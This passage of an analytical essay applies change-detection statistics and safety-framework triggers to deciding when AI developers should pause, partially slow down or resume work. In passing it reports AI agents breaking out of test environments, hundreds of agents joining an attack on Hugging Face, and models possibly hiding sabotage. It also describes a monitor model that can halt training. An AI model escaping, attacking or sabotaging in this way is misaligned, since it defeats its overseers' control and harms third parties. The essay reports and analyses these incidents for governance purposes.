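where $\gamma$ is the average number of weeks between false alarms. If the company accepts one false alarm a year, the delay is $\ln 52/0.386$, or about 10 weeks. If it accepts only one in ten years, the delay is about 16 weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer always adds about six weeks in this example.

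The size of the change has a much larger effect:

| New rate of incidents per week | Evidence per week | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.108 | 37 weeks | 58 weeks |
| 2 | 0.386 | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 3 | 1.296 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The formula is a first-order approximation and overstates the delays for numbers this small. If the company updates the sum after every incident, a direct calculation for the doubled rate gives average delays of about 5 and 11 weeks. At the setting for one false alarm a year, five incidents within about five days would trigger the alarm.

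CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same frequency of false alarms. But in a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, Shiryaev's rule was faster unless the change came very early. A company with a reasonable idea of when danger might begin can gain some speed by using Shiryaev's rule.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The example assumes that the company knows the normal rate of incidents and that only danger can change it. But incidents also rise with use. If use doubles every six months, there will be two incidents a week after the first six months even if each system is as safe as before, and the alarm will probably sound soon afterwards. The company can count incidents per hour of use instead, but an agent that works alone for a day has many more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers questions for a day.

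The count also depends on how hard people look for incidents. When Anthropic searched its old test runs in July 2026, it found three break-ins by the next day. A sum based on discovery dates would have risen three quarters of the way to the once-a-year alarm, even though the incidents had happened over several months. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were hardly 700 independent pieces of evidence.

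Nobody knows how much the rate would rise, either. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* extends Shiryaev's approach to this case, using only a range of possible new rates with a probability for each. This helps if danger shows up as more incidents of a familiar kind, but not if the first sign is the catastrophe or if a model hides its sabotage.

The running sum is also slow to detect gradual change. If the rate rises gradually from one incident a week to two over a year, the sum doesn't trend upward until the rate passes 1.44, which takes 23 weeks. If the test were tuned to smaller changes, the sum would start to climb sooner, but evidence would accumulate more slowly.

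Finally, Shiryaev's loss counts every week of delay equally. When AI improves exponentially, the tenth week of delay may do much more harm than the first. Halme and Koivunen describe a solution by Vincent Poor (1998) for cases where the harm from delay grows by a factor $\beta$ each period. Poor's solution adds $\ln\beta$ to the running sum at every step. If the harm doubles every four months, this adds 0.04 a week, and if it doubles every month, it adds 0.16. For comparison, the sum falls by 0.31 in an average week before the change.

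At the same alarm level, these additions make the alarm sound earlier but also cause more false alarms. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that an exponential penalty calls for an earlier alarm than a constant one when the rule weighs delay against false alarms. A company that keeps its old limit on false alarms has to raise the alarm level again, and loses much of the time gained.

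So a count of incidents shouldn't automatically trigger a pause. The calculations are more useful for checking companies' promises. For example, a company might say it will notice a doubling of incidents within two weeks, with a false alarm only once in ten years. Even the best test can't do that on a count like this.

### Safety frameworks as stopping rules

Developers' own rules are mostly triggered by capabilities rather than incidents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. A company commits to stop development if a worrying capability appears before the company has the right protections.

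OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability. At the High level, a model needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also has to protect it during development. The Critical triggers are, in short:

| Area | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the laboratory work for a biological threat without human help |
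| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Do research as a superhuman scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row |

In each case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could specify these safeguards before they work, although elsewhere the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development.

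The second self-improvement trigger is late by design. Three months at five times the 2024 pace produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace, so the model could be far beyond the trigger by the time the company is sure it has crossed it. The framework calls this trigger a lagging indicator. Its early indicator, a superhuman scientist, is much harder to measure.

A good rule also needs a buffer, so that the company starts to react before the model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. But it doesn't say how far below the threshold the buffer begins. The right distance depends on how much the model can improve while the company reacts, so a fixed buffer gives the company less time when progress speeds up.

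An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The people who decide whether the rule's conditions have been met are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue, and a rule fixed in advance should resist that commercial pressure.

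Rivals' actions can also change the threshold. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it concludes that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's lead condition because it concerns how strong the safeguards are, not whether to pause.

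Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026. The company has since moved towards a different default. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers.

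Under the old default, development continued unless someone found a reason to stop. A review at each stage reverses this, so development stops unless someone finds sufficient reason to continue. The change matters most when evidence is missing or ambiguous, as it usually is near a threshold, but it also causes more false alarms.

OpenAI has also automated part of the response. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can halt a research task within 35 seconds. A second model monitors the one in training and can trigger the stop itself. If the control system fails, it blocks the requests it controls until it works again. Control Room removes most of the delay between deciding to stop and stopping, but it wouldn't have helped in June 2026, when staff saw an alert and judged that the tests could continue.

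Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a trigger that several companies could share, based on *perplexity*. This measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 scored 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree not to go below a common limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

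Such a limit is useful because it applies before anyone has seen the dangerous ability. But companies use different test data, and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without any change in its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. OpenAI has since proposed combining perplexity with other tests and adjusting the limits as safety methods improve, but it didn't say who would enforce the limits.

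### Two precautions

Two of OpenAI's decisions show how hard it is to judge a rule by its results. Both times the company acted because it could not rule out danger.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

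In July 2025, OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model would help people without expertise make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomised trial of whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and found no significant effect on their main measure.

The evidence is too weak to call one alarm correct and the other false. The Critical rating confirms only that Astra had the ability, judged by OpenAI's own tests and threshold. Because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release, we can't tell whether a catastrophe would have followed without the slowdown. The trial's result was not statistically significant, but there could still be a modest real effect, and novices in a supervised laboratory may be a poor guide to what a determined group could do.

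Even if we knew for certain whether each of the two alarms was correct, we would learn little about the rule. The chance that exactly one of two alarms is correct is $2\times0.25\times0.75$, or 37.5 percent, whether each has a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance of being right. We would need many more alarms to tell a cautious rule from a precise one. If each alarm had a 25 percent chance of being right, even ten alarms would all be false about 6 percent of the time.

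The two precautions also needed different amounts of evidence. Safeguards at the High level mainly affect a model's release and use little or no margin, so a small chance of danger can justify them. The response to Astra slowed development itself. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to Astra, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the new measures.

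"Cannot rule out" is a weak standard in one respect, because it depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. Once models reach the top of the tests' scale, every new model may meet the standard. So a company that uses it should tie only minor responses to it and require a probability estimate for major ones.

### Spending a little at a time

A leader can respond to weak evidence by using only part of its margin. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its partial pause in August 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 percent more compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, this overhead slows research by about a tenth and uses up about three days of margin a month.

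On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

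Such partial responses make sense if the first months of safety work remove more risk than later ones. Suppose a leader has a margin of twelve months. If it spends them all on one danger, the first three months remove 15 points of risk, the next three remove 8, the next three 4 and the last three 3, for the usual total of 30. If there is no danger now, there is again a 20 percent chance that a different one comes later.

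The leader loses very little by spending the first three months early. If danger comes later, it will still have nine months and will miss only the least useful three, which were worth 3 points. The loss is on average a fifth of that, or 0.6 points, so spending them pays if danger is more than 0.6/15.6, or 4 percent, likely. Each further step gains less and cuts deeper into the reserve:

| Months spent in total | Threshold without a delay cost | Threshold if a full slowdown costs 3 points |
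|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 9% |
| 6 | 9% | 18% |
| 9 | 29% | 42% |
| 12 | 50% | 63% |

If danger is 15 percent likely and delay itself does no harm, the leader should spend six months and keep six. Its expected loss is then 2.2 points, compared with 4.5 if it spends nothing and 5.1 if it spends everything. When all months were equally useful, the leader did best at 15 percent by spending nothing. So people who agree on the probability of danger can still disagree about a short slowdown, because they disagree about how useful the first months would be.

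The limits can also change as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project suggests first requiring that a small share of compute, such as 5 percent, go to published safety research, then raising the share to 25 percent once the requirement clearly produces safety work and little capability progress. The government would measure the models' abilities and tighten or loosen the limits accordingly.

But a half-measure can be worse than either extreme. Suppose protection against the danger takes nine months to develop and is useless until it is finished. A leader that stops after six months gains no protection, and its remaining six months are too few to develop protection against a later danger. At a 15 percent chance of danger, its expected loss is 9.6 points, about twice the loss from using all of its margin or none. If the unfinished work carries over, this extra loss disappears, because the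 leader can finish the work when the later danger comes.

Slowing down while a dangerous model keeps running is another bad compromise, and so is a shared capability limit that lets every follower catch up. If the leader waits at the limit for a year, several rivals may reach the limit before it rises, leaving the leader no margin for the next danger. Pachocki's proposal has this problem unless the monitoring milestone gives protection that lasts well beyond the limit.

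### When to resume

Change detection only covers when to raise the alarm, so a leader that has slowed down needs a second rule for when to start again. The evidence that triggered the slowdown is often useless for this. If the company stops the tests in which its agents misbehaved, the incidents will stop whether or not the models have become safer, so a lack of incidents during the pause is not a reason to end it.

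Before resuming, the company needs evidence that the cause is gone. OpenAI later disclosed that its pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This addressed how the agent had got out, and OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break through the new barriers. These measures provide less evidence about why the agent tried to get out. The resumption in July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face, had also followed repairs to the weaknesses staff knew about.

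Anthropic's delayed pre-training is due to start in January, but Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. The company will judge this progress itself and hasn't set a measurable standard.

A leader with a limited margin can also use the table of thresholds above to decide when to resume. If danger still looks 15 percent likely after six months, the leader should resume, because the next three months are worth more in reserve. If new evidence raises the probability to 40 percent, it should keep waiting. So a leader may have to resume while it still sees considerable danger, because a rival will overtake it if it waits for certainty.

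Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, wants the opposite default. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he preferred a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium would stay in place until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks humanity has not shown that it can build superintelligence safely or that it has the legitimacy to do so.

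If the evidence is unclear when a pause expires, development restarts automatically, perhaps too early, whereas a moratorium stays in force, perhaps for much too long, and the people who would benefit from development have to overcome the deadlock. Ord's default, the moratorium, fits a danger that could be permanent and that nobody can yet measure well. It needs an agreement that binds all the leading developers, because a single company can't keep a moratorium going after its margin runs out.

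According to the interview summary, a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, by letting computing power build up, or by leaving many developers just below the permitted level, ready to race when the ban ends. But a long moratorium might also come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain. If the build-up of computing power is the main worry, governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment.

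An open-ended ban still needs a rule for ending it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Unless the parties agree beforehand on what evidence would justify ending the ban, each can later claim that its own evidence is enough.
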